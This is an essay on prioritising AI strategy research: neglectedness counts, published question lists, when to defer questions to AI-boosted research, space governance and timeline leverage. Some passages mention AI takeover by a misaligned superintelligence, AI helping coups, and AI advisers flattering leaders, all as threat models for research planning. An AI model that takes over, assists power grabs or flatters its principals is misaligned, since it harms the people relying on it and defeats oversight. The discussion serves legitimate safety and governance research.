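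Taken literally, the logarithmic model has the absurd implication that the best question to work on is one nobody has thought of yet, because 1/*N* grows without limit as *N* approaches zero. Some people believe that the most creative researchers should look for problems nobody has noticed. Karnofsky argued against this in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022). He observed that people interested in doing the most good seem to have found their top causes and most important considerations very early, and he expected more from known questions that hardly anyone was working on.

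Allan Dafoe was sceptical of searching for the most neglected problem. Rozendal and colleagues quote him as saying that people were too unsure which core problems were precise enough to work on separately. He advised newcomers to get a general sense of the field first.

### Areas, questions and hard versions

A busy area can contain questions that almost nobody studies. *AI governance and strategy*, by Barnard and Robertson, lists possible research on AI regulation and related subjects. They found many case studies of how particular industries are regulated, but Barnard knew of no statistical work estimating how much a new regulatory agency reduces accidents on average. He also wanted similar estimates for the voluntary standards of the US agency NIST. He acknowledged that the scarcity of good data and natural experiments helps explain the gap. Neither he nor Robertson had held a job in AI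 governance, so they may have missed some work, but the example shows why it is too coarse to call all of AI regulation crowded.

Even when many people study a question, they may all avoid its hardest version. Karnofsky thought that institutions with a reputation for working on these questions often had constraints, cultures or styles that kept them from the most important versions. For example, a university researcher might need results that a journal will publish, and a government adviser might need a recommendation that a minister can use this year. An employee of an AI company can study how to release a model safely, but might find it awkward to study whether the company should exist.

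Alignment research has the same problem. Karnofsky saw plenty of projects that a capable newcomer could join, and some that went after the hardest parts of the problem, but very few that fit both descriptions. He wanted someone to describe an experiment whose result would change people's minds about how difficult alignment is, but he could not easily describe even a hypothetical one himself. The area had hundreds of researchers by then, but he knew of fewer than 10 people who were highly focused on this question or likely to produce noticeable insights about it within a year or so.

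How neglected a question is also depends on whose work is counted. Barnard doubted that people worried about extinction should put much effort into the misuse of AI by terrorists, partly because he thought national security agencies had recognised the danger and would handle it well. If he is right, counting only specialists in existential risk would make the question look far more neglected than it is. Specialists can also discuss a question for years while no government does anything to prepare. Barnett and Scher think the world should be able to halt AI development on demand and currently can't, so their Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, calls for urgent action from the US national security community.

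### Counting people, papers and money

Karnofsky made a well-informed guess in 2022 that fewer than 20 people were working full-time on questions like those on his list. He included only full-time employees of organisations with more than one person, so he left out independent researchers and anyone who did this work alongside another job.

As of July 2026, the 80,000 Hours guide put the number of people doing dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI at "probably only dozens". 80,000 Hours did not publish a tally behind this estimate. Comparing it with Karnofsky's estimate does not give a growth rate, because the two cover different work. Karnofsky included questions about how difficult alignment is and how funders should invest their money, while 80,000 Hours included the governance of space and which moral theories people should use to judge the future.

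By September 2025, organisations in the wider field of AI safety had the equivalent of roughly 1,100 full-time staff, about 600 of them in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. If "dozens" means 50, strategy researchers make up fewer than one in 20 of the 2025 staff. If returns are logarithmic and governance staff grew fivefold, one more person in governance would have achieved a fifth as much in 2025 as in 2022. However, some of the increase may come from a more thorough search for organisations.

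These totals are rough. They depend on guesses about what share of an organisation's staff work on safety, and they miss some Chinese institutes, as well as academics who do safety research but don't belong to a safety organisation. The count included 10 full-time technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member of the center estimated that it had 18. The count included 25 for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there thought that only about a quarter of its work was specifically relevant to advanced AI.

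For universities, there is a count of papers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. It identified work on safety and ethics with a list of keywords and then a language model, and classified 2,874 papers as purely about safety (2.8% of all the papers collected), 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as a mixture.

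That share is small, but we can learn little directly from it about strategy research because the conferences mostly publish technical work. A political scientist's article on AI and the balance of power would appear elsewhere. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. A cruder sign of growth in AI governance is the number of researchers on Google Scholar who list it as an interest, which rose from about 45 in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025.

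Money has been less scarce than people and well-defined projects. Karnofsky wrote that the major funders concerned with the long-run future together controlled tens of billions of dollars. He thought they would be excited to offer a $1 billion prize for the right result in alignment if someone could work out which result deserved it. He knew of nobody working on that problem in the form he had in mind. Such a question needs someone who can make it precise enough for a grant to be useful. A donor who sees only that it receives little funding might miss this and conclude that it needs a grant.

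### How counts exaggerate neglect

Vaintrob warns in *ITN 201* that people often define a problem broadly when they estimate its importance and narrowly when they count the people working on it. Her example is improving decisions in powerful institutions. Saner decisions by governments and large companies would be enormously valuable, and few people describe their job as "improving institutional decision-making". But auditors, judges, journalists and management consultants all do work that affects how well institutions decide. An estimate that leaves these people out will make an additional researcher look far more useful than they would be.

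Many questions in AI strategy can seem more neglected than they are if we overlook work in other fields. For example, whether a few companies will come to dominate the AI industry is very important for the concentration of power, and perhaps a handful of strategy researchers study it. But economists have studied market concentration for generations, and investors have a strong incentive to forecast which AI companies will survive. A fair comparison would either count that work or narrow the question to something it doesn't cover, such as what a company could do politically if it controlled the only system able to automate AI research.

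Broad definitions can mislead in another way, which Vaintrob shows with a deliberately silly example. Suppose a charity plans to vaccinate 100 people, then redefines its mission to include 100,000 more who are extremely hard to reach because they live in a war zone. The mission is now about 1,000 times as important and still just as neglected. If the charity assumes that tractability can fall by a factor of 100 at most, its work looks ten times better than before, even though the next donation will vaccinate the same people.

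This can happen without anyone being dishonest. For example, preparing for an intelligence explosion could include making sure people eventually share distant galaxies fairly. Including the galaxies makes the problem look vastly more important but gives nobody a way to influence what happens to them. Vaintrob suggests defining the problem by the work people can actually do. "Improve our understanding of an intelligence explosion" is a less inspiring goal than "prepare for the intelligence explosion", but it is much easier to say who is working on it and what an extra person could add.

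People also know their own community's work best, so they may call a question neglected when another community is studying it. Vaintrob calls this error the "insider's curse". Roytburg and Miller's study suggests that AI researchers are quite prone to it. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and that 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the connections between the two. The fields overlap, since safety researchers study how humans can supervise complex AI systems and ethics researchers study who should answer for what such systems do. Someone who reads only safety papers could easily conclude that accountability for AI companies is neglected without having read the literature on it.

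Past work is also easy to overlook. A question may have no one working on it today because several good researchers tried to answer it and gave up.

Vaintrob adds that people can also underestimate how neglected a problem is. A problem can get much discussion but hardly any serious work, and a new method can make an old problem worth revisiting. She compares such methods to fracking, which made oil and gas accessible in places where conventional drillers had already taken what they could.

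### What the published lists have in common

Several researchers have published lists of questions or projects they would like someone to take up. Karnofsky's list has questions about alignment, strategy and how AI progress might speed up. Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024), a series by Lukas Finnveden, covers projects outside alignment that would be especially valuable if transformative AI arrived within about ten years. Barnett and Scher at MIRI catalogue about 400 questions. In *Which questions can't we punt?*, Vaintrob and her co-authors look for questions that people need to answer before AI can take over much of the research. The table compares the main themes of these lists, and a dash means that a subject is not one of a list's main themes.

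| Question | Karnofsky, 2022 | Finnveden, 2024 | MIRI, 2025 | Vaintrob and co-authors, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How hard is alignment? | Central | Left out on purpose | Assumed to be very hard | Mainly risks before superintelligence |
| How fast will AI progress, and what will it change first? | Yes | Explosive growth is a premise | Yes, with a focus on computing power | Central |
| What should companies and governments do as transformative AI approaches? | Yes | Yes | Yes, including emergency plans | Partly, through checks and balances |
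| Should AI progress slow down, and how? | Briefly | Partly, through less rushed governance | Central | Only for particular uses of AI |
| Who might gain too much power? | Indirectly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| How will AI affect people's ability to find the truth? | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| What do people owe to digital minds? | – | Yes | – | Mostly postponed |
| What outcome should people aim for? | Central | – | Briefly, for each scenario | Yes, for the medium term |

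The lists agree most about the path of AI progress and about what companies and governments should do as transformative AI gets close. They agree least about digital minds. Finnveden thought people could make progress on whether such minds have rights and on policies to protect them. Vaintrob and her co-authors would leave much of the detail until later, including exactly how companies should respond when an AI system reports on its own welfare.

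Most of Barnard and Robertson's list is closer to policy than Barnett and Scher's. It includes the questions of how the European Union's AI board will work and why the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was so effective. A researcher could start on either of these right away, whereas Barnett and Scher concede that many of their own questions are still one or two steps away from being well-defined projects.

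Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people influenced several of them. Finnveden says few of his ideas are original, and he thanks Joe Carlsmith, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Daniel Kokotajlo, Fin Moorhouse and Carl Shulman, among others. Vaintrob thanks Cotton-Barratt and Moorhouse for comments on *ITN 201*. Barnett and Scher, at MIRI, are further from this circle, but they also rely on a forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues for how soon AI might outperform people at most cognitive tasks. If Kokotajlo is wrong about that, several lists could be wrong for the same reason.

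The disagreements may be more informative. Barnett and Scher believe that an internationally coordinated halt is the most credible way to avoid extinction, and they chose most of their questions accordingly. Someone who thinks a halt is impossible will find many of their 400 questions irrelevant, however few people are working on them. Researchers at Forethought also disagree. Vaintrob and her co-authors would put off most questions about space governance, but the organisation has run a six-month fellowship on it with three full-time scholars. Some of its staff want a think tank for space policy, partly because the space industry seems to spend only tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, so a small organisation could make a difference. They are much less sure of this idea than of their others, since space might become important only late in an intelligence explosion.

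80,000 Hours gives its own view of what is neglected by recommending Forethought's *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, which argues for preparing now for many AI problems besides misalignment. That breadth could encourage useful work in many areas. It also makes it more important to check each problem separately, because people can go on believing that everything except misalignment is neglected long after some of those problems have started getting enough attention.

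### When neglect is a warning

A question may be neglected because it is hopeless. No amount of money can solve a problem if nobody has a method that works, and Vaintrob notes that an approach can turn out to be a complete dud. It therefore matters why so few people work on a question. If twenty capable people tried to predict the politics of the 2060s and all gave up, their failure is evidence against making another attempt. If nobody has tried because the question is new or falls between two academic disciplines, the lack of researchers is much weaker evidence that it is hard.

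80,000 Hours gives some examples of abstract work that had practical results. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, for example, were among the first to ask whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, which few people took seriously at the time. Anthropic now has AI welfare on its agenda. These examples show that work in a small and strange-looking field can sometimes have results, but they were picked out afterwards because they succeeded, so they don't show how many similar efforts failed.

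Some questions are dangerous to publish on. A paper can give a malicious reader an idea, and Rozendal and colleagues point out that once a plan becomes public, people with opposing aims can frustrate it. Suppose a researcher works out which company would be most likely to defy an international limit on AI, and how. A regulator could use the analysis, but so could the company. Such risks can be a good reason to leave a question alone. They also keep some work private, so a subject with no publications may already have people working on it.

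Other questions are neglected because they are hard to explain. The computer engineer Wei Dai distinguishes *legible* safety problems, which company leaders and policymakers can easily understand, from *illegible* ones, which they find obscure or tend not to notice. An AI that tells a teenager how to make a bomb is a legible problem, while an AI that gives millions of people plausible but subtly bad moral advice for decades is a much less legible one.

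Dai's distinction supports an argument against working on legible problems, the ones everyone can see. If leaders won't release a powerful AI while such a problem remains, solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the problems that leaders would overlook. It might then be better to work on the illegible problems, or to make them legible so that leaders have a reason to wait.

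The argument depends on leaders delaying a release until obvious flaws are fixed. They don't always do this, since companies already sell models that they know users can trick into breaking the rules. When a company would release the model anyway, fixing the flaw prevents harm without bringing the release forward. The argument is also weaker if solving the legible problem gives researchers tools for the illegible ones. Even so, it is a reason to be cautious about headcounts, because a hundred more people working on a legible problem might speed up deployment as well as make it safer.

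Funders have trouble with illegible problems too. A commenter replying to Rozendal and colleagues thought that abstract research needs so many different methods that donors struggle to evaluate it. In the commenter's view, donors then favour arguments that are easy to follow, and the field prepares only for dangers that many people can understand. The commenter wanted the richest donors to take more risks. A foundation with $10 billion has to give away at least $500 million a year to stop growing, so it could occasionally spend $1 million on ideas that most people consider crazy. This might work if someone can tell promising strange ideas from worthless ones, but the commenter thinks donors lack that skill.

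An illegible problem is also less likely to affect decisions. 80,000 Hours warns that macrostrategy research is often abstract and doesn't always suggest an immediate policy. Even a very good answer achieves little if nobody who could act on it can understand it. A researcher who takes up such a problem therefore has to both solve it and explain it, and explaining it may be harder.

### How quickly neglect can end

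In 2022, slowing down AI was close to a neglected question. It appeared in Karnofsky's list mainly as an example, when he asked how much people should value a five-year delay in transformative AI. He did not ask how to cause one.

In 2023 an open letter called for a moratorium on training the most powerful systems, and Roytburg and Miller note that it drew support from both the safety and the ethics communities. Two campaign groups, Pause AI and ControlAI, started the same year, and by 2025 they had about 30 full-time staff between them. MIRI, which had spent most of its history on technical research, began moving towards policy and communications in the middle of 2023, and two years later it published an agenda mainly about a halt. By September 2026 the head of Anthropic was calling for the industry to control its pace.

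Claims of neglect go out of date faster than most claims about research, because a persuasive list of neglected questions attracts people to those questions. By 2026, for example, slower AI progress was getting considerable attention, though a reader of Karnofsky's list might have concluded that nobody was thinking about it. Vaintrob and her co-authors also warn that arguing an area is important and historically neglected isn't enough, since AI may soon do much of the work.

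Public argument about slowing down has grown faster than research on how to do it. Barnett and Scher ask which computers governments would need to monitor once a halt began, and what governments could use to control AI besides computing power and security. They also think it might take decades to understand AI well enough to end a halt safely. Arguing about whether to slow down doesn't answer these questions. The general question now has plenty of attention, but many of the narrower ones have only just become clear enough for a newcomer to work on. On the S-curve, this is the stage when an extra researcher starts to achieve the most.

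## Which questions can be left for later

A question can be important, tractable and neglected, and still be a poor choice to work on in 2026, because AI systems may soon answer it with much less effort. *Deferral* means leaving a question to later researchers who can use those systems. Some authors call this punting.

Lizka Vaintrob wrote the main argument for leaving some AI strategy questions for later, *Which questions can't we punt?*, with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar. It appeared around the start of 2026.

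### The argument for waiting

AI strategy has far more open questions than researchers, so a researcher who spends a year on one question can't spend it on another.

The next premise is that AI will eventually multiply the world's capacity for strategy research, and that more people will also start paying attention. Vaintrob and her co-authors end the "early period" a month or two after capacity reaches a hundred times today's level, to give the new capacity time to produce something. They guess that this is about 5 years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. They describe the guess as eyeballed and give no model for it.

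Research done on a question today adds very little if a hundred times as much will be done before anyone needs the answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the example of drug discovery in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If AI will soon find promising drugs much faster than people can, a laboratory searching by hand makes a difference only until then.

Vaintrob and her co-authors conclude that strategy researchers should concentrate on decisions that people will have to make during the early period. For problems that belong to later stages, they would start by assuming that a question can wait, and take it up only if there is a positive reason to think it urgent. They go through several areas in this way:

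| Area | Can wait | Worth studying now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A legal system for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI, and which jobs legal systems do at present |
| Alignment | Plans for agents whose intelligence grows without limit | Misalignment in the systems of the next few years |
| Coups | Defences against coups that only very strong AI makes possible | Nearer coups, and precedents that could affect later ones |
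| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Basic concepts, and a rough idea of what might happen midway through the transition |
| Acausal trade (a proposed form of cooperation between agents who cannot communicate) | Most of the detailed arguments | Basic concepts, and whether it could matter early |

They treat deals with AI systems and the welfare of digital minds in much the same way. In every area, it makes sense to ask when a problem will arise, because the answer determines whether the other questions can wait. They also recommend a quick first attempt at most questions they would postpone, in case they are wrong about the timing.

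The argument assumes that AI progress is fairly continuous, so that useful AI research assistants come before superintelligence. Vaintrob and her co-authors accept that they might not come first if AI improved extremely suddenly. Someone who expects a jump straight to superintelligence can't count on help from moderately capable AI beforehand, so they have more reason to study the alignment of superintelligence today.

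### What a researcher-year is worth

An invented example shows how much timing matters. Suppose ten people work on each of two equally important questions. One question bears on a decision in year 3, and the other on a decision in year 8. At the end of year 5, AI multiplies research capacity by 100, so any question still open gets the equivalent of 1,000 researchers. If returns are logarithmic, the value of an extra researcher-year is proportional to 1/*L*, where *L* is the total labour spent on the question before the decision.

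For the decision in year 3, *L* is 3 × 10, or 30 researcher-years. For the decision in year 8, it is 5 × 10 plus 3 × 1,000, or 3,050. An extra researcher-year now is therefore worth about 100 times as much on the earlier decision. Without AI, the later decision would get only 80 researcher-years, and the ratio would be less than 3.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the later decision also falls in year 3, perhaps because of a sudden crisis. The value of an extra researcher-year on it is then

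0.8 × 1/3,050 + 0.2 × 1/30 ≈ 0.0069

compared with 1/30, or about 0.033, for the earlier decision. The hundredfold difference has shrunk to about fivefold. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities.

| Chance that the later decision falls in year 3 | Value of work on it now, relative to the earlier decision |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% |

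Once the chance of an early decision is more than a few percent, the size of the AI boost hardly matters. If capacity rose a thousandfold rather than a hundredfold, the 21% in the table would fall only to 20%.

In the 20% case, about 96% of the value of working on the later question comes from the possibility that it arrives early. A researcher who takes it up should therefore write for an official who has to decide in year 3 without a brilliant AI adviser. A report that assumes five more years of AI progress would miss nearly all of the value.

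AI help could also come late. If capacity doesn't jump until year 15, the latest date in the authors' range, an extra researcher-year on the year-8 decision is worth 38% as much as one on the year-3 decision. If the jump comes after only 18 months, both questions get more than 1,500 researcher-years before anyone has to decide, and an extra year of human work on either adds little. On this model, human strategy research matters most if AI help arrives late.

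The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar point in a comment on the essay. If there is a 50% chance that a large amount of later work will make today's work on a topic redundant, today's work loses about half its value, and if the chance is 90%, about nine-tenths. The best project on one topic is often more than twice as good as the best on another, so a researcher might reasonably stay with a late-stage topic even after halving its value. Ord concluded that lateness should count against a topic without ruling it out.

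His reasoning also suggests how to divide researchers among topics. If returns are logarithmic, the labour on each topic should be proportional to the chance that it will still matter. For three equally important topics with a 0%, 50% and 90% chance of becoming redundant, 16 researchers should be split so that 10 work on the first, 5 on the second and 1 on the third. This is more work on late-stage topics than a quick first attempt at each would require.

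Cotton-Barratt agreed with the arithmetic, but he and Ord disagreed about how confident anyone could be that help would come in time. Ord found it hard to go above 90% for most topics, because people outside the AI companies might not have access to the best tools, AI might become good at engineering long before philosophy, and an idea might need years of discussion before leaders would act on it. Cotton-Barratt thought that more than 90% was sometimes reasonable. He suggested that someone before the industrial revolution could have safely predicted that people would be much better equipped to think about space strategy by the time anyone went to the moon.

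The moon landing example favours leaving questions for later, because the landing came some two centuries after the industrial revolution began. In an intelligence explosion, the AI that causes a problem and the AI that can analyse it might arrive only months apart, and the one that causes it might come first. Ord's caution seems right for most topics, though some, such as the division of distant galaxies, look more like the moon landing.

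Cotton-Barratt also wanted researchers to think separately about the futures in which help from AI does not arrive. Those futures will probably go worse, but it is unclear whether researchers today have more influence over them. Researchers can make those futures less likely by getting AI ready to help.

### Why some later problems need work now

MacAskill and Moorhouse, who also work with Forethought, were responding to a more extreme view that nearly everything except alignment can wait. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence will take over, so the other problems won't matter, while people can ask an aligned one to solve them. They agree that some problems can wait. They think that molecular manufacturing and technology for reshaping people's preferences will come late, so preparing for them now has limited value, though they would still like a few people to become experts. But they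 give several reasons not to leave everything to superintelligence.

Some problems arise before there is AI capable of solving them. For example, a dictator might need only moderately capable AI to take over a country. If superintelligence arrived a year later, the dictator would control it, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before the danger of an AI takeover, because AI can more easily help seize power when it works for people who already have some power.

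Delays mean that research is needed earlier. Suppose the year-8 decision in the earlier example is whether to sign a treaty, and the treaty takes four years to negotiate. The negotiators need the research by year 4, before the AI boost and after only 40 researcher-years of work. An extra researcher-year spent on the treaty now is then worth 75% as much as one spent on the year-3 decision, instead of 1%.

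AI may not do much to shorten such delays. During the Covid pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting about the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one cause was a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A faster drug trial would not have changed that rule. Politicians and company heads also tend to stay in their jobs for years, so the people who handle an intelligence explosion may already be in those jobs when it begins.

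Early decisions can set precedents. Countries are working out norms and laws for autonomous weapons, and these could affect the size of drone armies much later. The internet's basic protocols still influence how people use it, decades after engineers chose them. Norms for AI, including norms about how to treat digital minds, might last as long.

Other opportunities depend on a *veil of ignorance*, meaning that people don't yet know who will win. America and China could agree that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them. For example, if the value of resources grows with the square root of their quantity, and all of them together are worth 1, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble is worth 0.20. Once one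 country has won, it no longer has a selfish reason to make the deal.

The winning country may also have no selfish reason to keep a deal it made earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very challenging, and hope that AI could help. The countries would then need to act after they have a way to enforce the agreement but before they know who will win, and there may be no such moment. That is a reason to study enforcement now, rather than find out during the race whether the agreement can be enforced in time.

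The same problem exists within a country. Almost everyone in America might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will have more reason to resist limits on it.

Finally, people can improve the help itself. They can change when it arrives, what it is like and who gets it:

- *When.* Researchers can collect data and write well-defined questions so that AI becomes useful for strategy sooner. Governments can also remove obstacles to using it. In early 2025, officials doing sensitive work in America and Britain could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. In the earlier example, getting the AI boost six months sooner would add almost 500 researcher-years to every later question.
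- *What kind.* An AI adviser might flatter a president, or it might press her to examine her assumptions. Developers are already writing documents that describe how their models should behave, and early choices in these could carry over to far more capable advisers.
- *Who.* If only the heads of a few companies have access to the best advice, other people will find it harder to hold them to account. MacAskill and Moorhouse want wide access, with exceptions for dangerous knowledge such as how to design biological weapons.

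These reasons are mostly compatible with the case for deferral, which also makes exceptions for opportunities that are closing and for work that would improve AI help. But MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which problems can wait for aligned superintelligence, while Vaintrob and her co-authors ask which can wait for a hundredfold increase in research capacity. That increase will probably come before aligned superintelligence, so more problems can wait for it. Many of the measures that MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend need little further research. For example, if outdated purchasing rules keep officials from using good AI tools, an experienced civil servant would be better than a strategist at getting the rules changed.

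Perhaps people should also answer some questions themselves, even if AI could answer them well. In *What would adults in the room know about AI risk*, a related post, Hadshar wanted a principled way to tell these apart from questions that AI can answer safely, and worried about mistakes in both directions. A town could sensibly ask an AI how much a new hospital would cost, but many residents would want to decide together whether they prefer the hospital or lower taxes.

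### Whether AI can do strategy research

The case for waiting depends on AI becoming good at strategy research in particular, which might happen much later than it does for programming or mathematics. A programmer can run a test, and a mathematician can check a proof, but nobody can quickly check whether a longer American lead would make the world safer. 80,000 Hours thinks it unwise to count on automating this work soon, because AI progress is uneven across skills.

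Forethought has identified similar obstacles. Developers often train models by rewarding answers that human raters like, but few raters are good judges of big strategic arguments. Models also have few excellent examples to learn from. Forethought therefore expects philosophy and strategy to keep lagging behind skills that are easier to train.

Oesterheld and colleagues have started on this problem by collecting conceptual arguments and having thoughtful people rate them. Researchers can use these ratings to check whether a model judges arguments as careful readers do. Forethought wants much more of this work, but thinks training would probably need dozens of times as many ratings. It has suggested asking graduate students in fields such as philosophy to supply examples and evaluations. It also wants tests that distinguish good reasoning from flattery, bland agreement and the avoidance of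 taboo conclusions, and software that helps models work through strategic questions.

If the raters for such a dataset share a mistaken assumption about AI, a model that learns to agree with them will share it too. A few small groups produce much of the field's work, so they would be wise to also look for raters outside those groups.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a way to get more feedback from reality. Developers could train an AI on historical records in chronological order, asking it, for example, to predict the events of 2016 when it had read only up to 2015. An AI with a long record of good forecasts would deserve some trust on questions that nobody can check yet. It is unclear how much, because someone can be excellent at predicting elections and still have bad ideas about what a government should do.

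Skill at technical research may not carry over to strategy. Strategy research involves hardly any engineering, so agents that are good at building experiments would not help much. A machine learning researcher can also spot a bad result by examining the code and data, whereas a strategy researcher may have only the argument itself to examine.

A hundredfold increase is hard to reach because the work people still have to do limits the gain. Suppose AI does 90% of the work of strategy research instantly and for free, but people still have to do the other 10%, such as deciding which conclusions to believe. Each researcher can then do at most ten times as much work as before, however many copies of the AI are running. A hundredfold increase without hiring anyone would require AI to do 99% of the work, including most of the checking. With a tenfold increase in the earlier example, the year-8 decision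 would get 350 researcher-years, and work on it now would be worth about 9% as much as work on the year-3 decision.

Poor AI research could even make people's judgement worse. Vaintrob and her co-authors worry that early systems might bury researchers in slop that seems convincing. A hundred plausible memos, half of them with a subtle error, might be less useful than one memo by someone reliable.

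They also think that AI may learn to do research with existing concepts before it can devise good new ones. If so, human work on concepts would stay valuable for longer. For example, someone who found a better way to think about AI systems made up of many smaller systems could help many AI researchers avoid the same confusion. This is a good argument for some conceptual work, but it is easy to abuse because it is hard to tell quickly whether a new concept is any good.

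Working on a question that can wait may also teach people how to delegate it to AI later. It is easier to hire a good accountant if you know some accounting, and the same is probably true of automated strategists. If a year of human work now made the 3,000 researcher-years of later AI work 1% more productive, it would be worth 30 ordinary researcher-years on that question. In the earlier example, this would raise its value from 1% to about 30% of the value of a researcher-year on the year-3 decision, so the year would still be better spent on the nearer decision.

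One reader of the essay wondered whether Forethought should do strategy research at all, or put all its effort into making a good handover to AI. In practice the two overlap a lot, because people need examples of good strategy research before they can train or test a model on it. But a group whose main aim was the handover would probably choose different projects. It might prefer a question whose answer people can check later, even over a more important one.

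### Space as a hard case

Space governance is about who may use resources beyond Earth, and on what terms. Vaintrob and her co-authors put the division of galaxies firmly after the early period, because nobody is about to settle another galaxy and people who do so later will presumably have far better advice. But some decisions about space may come much sooner, and there are reasons to think that whoever gets there first could keep a permanent advantage.

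MacAskill and Moorhouse compare claiming resources in space with Russia's expansion. Partly because of its better weapons, Russia grew from a modest state in the mid-1500s to an empire about 50 times as large by 1900, and it still benefits from that land. The Solar System offers much more. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, and asteroids, moons and other planets hold large amounts of materials that are scarce here. A company that built the first large industry in space could eventually have more resources than everyone on Earth combined, without attacking anyone. Rivals would also have to overcome Earth's gravity to follow it.

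Other stars might give first movers an even more lasting advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that in under a minute the Sun produces enough energy to send a one-kilogram probe at 99% of the speed of light towards each of the 10 billion galaxies that might be within reach. This is only the minimum energy needed, and people would still have to build the probes and find a way to stop them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that settled star systems would be easy to defend, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances and a cloud of dust could destroy anything arriving at that speed. If so, the first allocation of stars might last indefinitely. But they know of no standard analysis of whether defenders would have the advantage, and in popular fiction, attackers often have it.

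These arguments show that the stakes could be very large, but not that anyone should work on the problem in 2026. For that, MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on nearer events. SpaceX has greatly reduced the cost of sending material into space, which has revived interest in space law. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought countries would probably make major new agreements by around 2027. The last significant agreement had by then lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, so new rules might still be in force during an intelligence explosion. For example, countries might soon settle who owns what they mine from an asteroid, and people could later apply the same principle to whole planets.

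The forecast of new agreements is a weak point, because it rests mostly on MacAskill and Moorhouse's correspondence with senior international civil servants. International negotiations also often take longer than participants expect. If no treaty is close, work on space is much less urgent.

An agreement also might not hold. A company that could seize most of the Solar System might ignore a treaty that its government signed decades earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a clear breach of international law would make other countries more likely to step in while they still could. This seems plausible if the first mover's lead is small and other countries notice quickly. Intervention would do much less against a country that was already far stronger than all the rest.

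Rules written now could also be bad. Diplomats in 2027 will know very little about the technology of an intelligence explosion, and a permanent division of space could lock in their mistakes. To reduce this danger, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule could be temporary, or could come into force only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. They also propose an agreement not to send missions beyond the Solar System without broad international consent. They hope countries would not object to this clause, because few people in space law are currently thinking about such missions.

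An agreement of that kind would make it safer to postpone the harder questions. People would only need to agree now that no single company or country should start taking the stars before others have had a chance to think, and they could decide later how to share them out. This is probably the best reason to do some work on space governance now. The amount of work is also fairly small. A few lawyers could draft the clause and find out whether any government would propose it, and they would not need a theory of an ideal galactic civilisation.

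The research would be worth more if the next agreement were likely to have a lasting effect. For someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that it will effectively decide who controls space, work now would have about 6% of the value of work on an equally important decision that is certain to come soon (see the 5% row in the earlier table). People who care deeply about the far future may think the stakes are large enough to make up for this, but they can now influence only one clause in a treaty that people may later ignore.

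### Spreading work across different futures

80,000 Hours recommends a portfolio in which most people work on nearer problems from AI while some look further ahead. It considers the objection to macrostrategy research that, because some threats from AI are already starting to appear, perhaps everyone should concentrate on surviving those and leave more speculative questions until later. It replies that nobody really knows which risks will be the most urgent or when it will be best to act on each, since a threat that seems speculative now could arrive suddenly and one that seems pressing could never materialize.

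This is sensible, but it leaves open how many people should look ahead, since almost any distribution of researchers is a portfolio of some kind. Ord's rule is more useful because it ties the amount of work on a topic to the chance that the work will still matter. Anyone who wants a different split can then say which probability they disagree with.

A portfolio also has to cover different *timelines*, the dates at which AI might reach some level of ability. People often argue for concentrating on short timelines because the danger would be greater and fewer people would have had time to prepare. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares three scenarios in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. *Leverage* here means how much good someone can expect to do if a given scenario happens,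 leaving aside how likely it is.

The note separates two kinds of work. Some work lowers the risk of an AI takeover, and its value is

(reduction in the probability of takeover) × (value of the future without a takeover)

Other work improves the future in which no takeover happens, for example by preventing coups. Its value is

(improvement in that future) × (probability of avoiding takeover)

Suppose a reform would make the future 2% better if there is no takeover. The reform adds 1.2% in expectation if the probability of avoiding takeover is 60%, and 1.8% if it is 90%. Forethought thinks this probability is higher on longer timelines, because society would have more time to learn and invest in safety, and AI would probably improve more slowly once it had automated its own research. It therefore concludes that work on improving the future probably has the most leverage if timelines are longer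 than 10 years.

The note favours timelines of 2 to 10 years for work on preventing takeover. It estimates that a future without takeover would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a fast transition brings a greater risk of extreme concentrations of power. It also estimates that the 2035 future would be 55–90% more valuable than the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would have more influence by 2045. These figures depend on contestable guesses about politics, and someone who expects America to become less democratic, or China to become more democratic, would get different ones.

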